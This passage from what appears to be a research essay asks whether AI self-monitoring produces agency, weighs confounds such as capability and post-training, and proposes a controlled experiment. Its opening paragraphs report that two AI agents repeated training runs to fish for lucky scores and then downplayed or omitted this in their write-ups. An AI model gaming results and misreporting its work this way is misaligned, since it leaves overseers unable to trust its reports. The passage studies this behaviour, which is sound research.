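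Both agents overstated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs, which made it more likely that they would get a good score by luck. If a useless method's scores vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above average. The transcripts show both agents recognised that the reruns would inflate their results. Fable 5 described them as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention them at all.

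The agents' reasoning contained the information missing from their write-ups, so this wasn't simply a failure of self-monitoring. Owen and Bye can't tell how much of the behaviour was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherence. If the agents were pursuing a high score, better self-monitoring might have helped them get one without making their reports more honest. Tests that rely on agents' reports may therefore underestimate how well some agents monitor their work.

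Agents can complete long tasks despite poor self-assessment, which suggests that better self-assessment is not the main reason they have improved. The comparison is imperfect, because the newest models Barkan and colleagues tested were from late 2025, while METR's results run to November 2026. The claim that self-monitoring scales to agency could still be true, because it concerns what happens when self-monitoring grows, and agency could also grow for other reasons.

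### Shared causes and reverse causation

Even if self-monitoring and agency did rise together across models, general capability could explain it. A more capable model knows more about which questions are hard, and it can also complete longer tasks. Let *r* be the correlation between two properties across many models, with M for monitoring, A for agency and C for capability. The correlation that remains after allowing for capability is

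*r*(MA given C) = (*r*(MA) − *r*(MC) *r*(AC)) / √((1 − *r*(MC)²)(1 − *r*(AC)²))

Suppose capability has a correlation of 0.7 with monitoring and 0.8 with agency. Monitoring and agency will then have a correlation of 0.56 even if they are uncorrelated when capability is held fixed. A plot of one against the other would show a fairly strong trend.

Controlling for capability can also hide a real effect. If self-monitoring makes a model more capable, and greater capability makes it a better agent, then comparing only equally capable models excludes this effect. So the comparison can't settle whether self-monitoring contributes to agency, even with good measurements of many models.

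Post-training is another shared cause. Preference training made one model much better at reporting injected concepts, and developers use reinforcement learning to produce agents. But Liu and colleagues describe the effect of post-training on metacognition as unclear. Hägele and colleagues argue that language models are not optimisers before reinforcement learning and that developers have to train them to act like optimisers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. Much of the rise in horizons may therefore come from developers' choice of training.

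Agency could also lead to self-monitoring. If 1% of an agent's steps contain an error that would ruin the task, the agent has an even chance of completing 69 steps without one. If it learns to catch and repair nine out of ten of these errors, it has the same chance of completing 693 steps without an unrepaired error. Training on long tasks should therefore strongly reward an agent for catching its errors, in which case the agency, or the training for it, would come before the monitoring.

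An agent can catch some of these errors without self-monitoring, because a crash or a failed test reveals them. Other errors are less obvious, so an agent that could sense when its own reasoning was unreliable would have an advantage. Hägele and colleagues suggest that error correction may explain why most of the models they tested became slightly more coherent with larger reasoning budgets. If so, monitoring helps an agent pursue a goal more steadily, but that doesn't mean it gives the agent a goal.

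Agency can also improve self-assessment by giving a model evidence about its own success rate. In Barkan and colleagues' contracts, models got this evidence only by acting, and some of them used it. GPT-4.1 did not, so the evidence isn't always enough.

### An experiment to separate them

To test whether self-monitoring produces agency, researchers would have to vary self-monitoring while keeping the rest of the model as similar as possible. They could train some copies of a base model to predict whether their own answers will be right. Control copies would train on the same questions for the same number of steps, but predict whether a different model's answers will be right. Both groups would learn which questions tend to be hard, but only the first group's training would encourage the models to learn about themselves.

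Neither group would train on tasks that involve acting. Before measuring agency, the researchers would check that the groups were equally good at ordinary questions and short tasks, and that the first group was better at self-assessment on unfamiliar subjects. They would also need to alter the model's internal signals, as in the experiments with injected concepts, to check that its self-assessments depended on its own processing.

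A third group would train on long tasks with reinforcement learning and receive no training in self-assessment. This would test whether agency produces monitoring. The possible explanations predict different results, compared with the control group:

| Explanation | After training in self-assessment | After training on long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Self-monitoring produces agency | Monitoring and goal pursuit both rise | Goal pursuit rises, but monitoring need not |
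| Agency produces self-monitoring | Only monitoring rises | Both rise |
| Each produces the other | Both rise | Both rise |
| Only shared causes link them | Only monitoring rises | Only goal pursuit rises |

Everitt and colleagues' measure of goal pursuit is a good starting point because it allows for differences in ability. But in their block-measuring task, a model does better if it detects that its estimate of a block's height is unreliable, so better self-monitoring could raise its score even if it had no stronger tendency to pursue the goal. Another of their tests avoids most of this problem. The model builds a tower that collapses at a set height, and the researchers record whether the model starts again.

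Agency in the fuller sense requires more than persistence at an assigned task, so the researchers should also run each model in the same harness with no assigned goal and check whether it steers towards the same outcome across unrelated situations. They could interrupt it with a different task, remove the earlier text and see whether it returns to what it was doing. If the first group monitored itself well by strict criteria but did none of this, it would be a counterexample to the claims that self-monitoring is agency or requires agency.

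The researchers would have to choose the questions in advance, because if a model had any influence over which questions it received, training in self-assessment could itself give it a lasting tendency to seek easy ones. They would also need to repeat the experiment at several model sizes, with several training runs at each, because the effect might appear only in large models. If self-monitoring improved at every size but goal pursuit did not increase, anyone who still believed that enough self-monitoring leads to agency would have to specify how much more a model needs.
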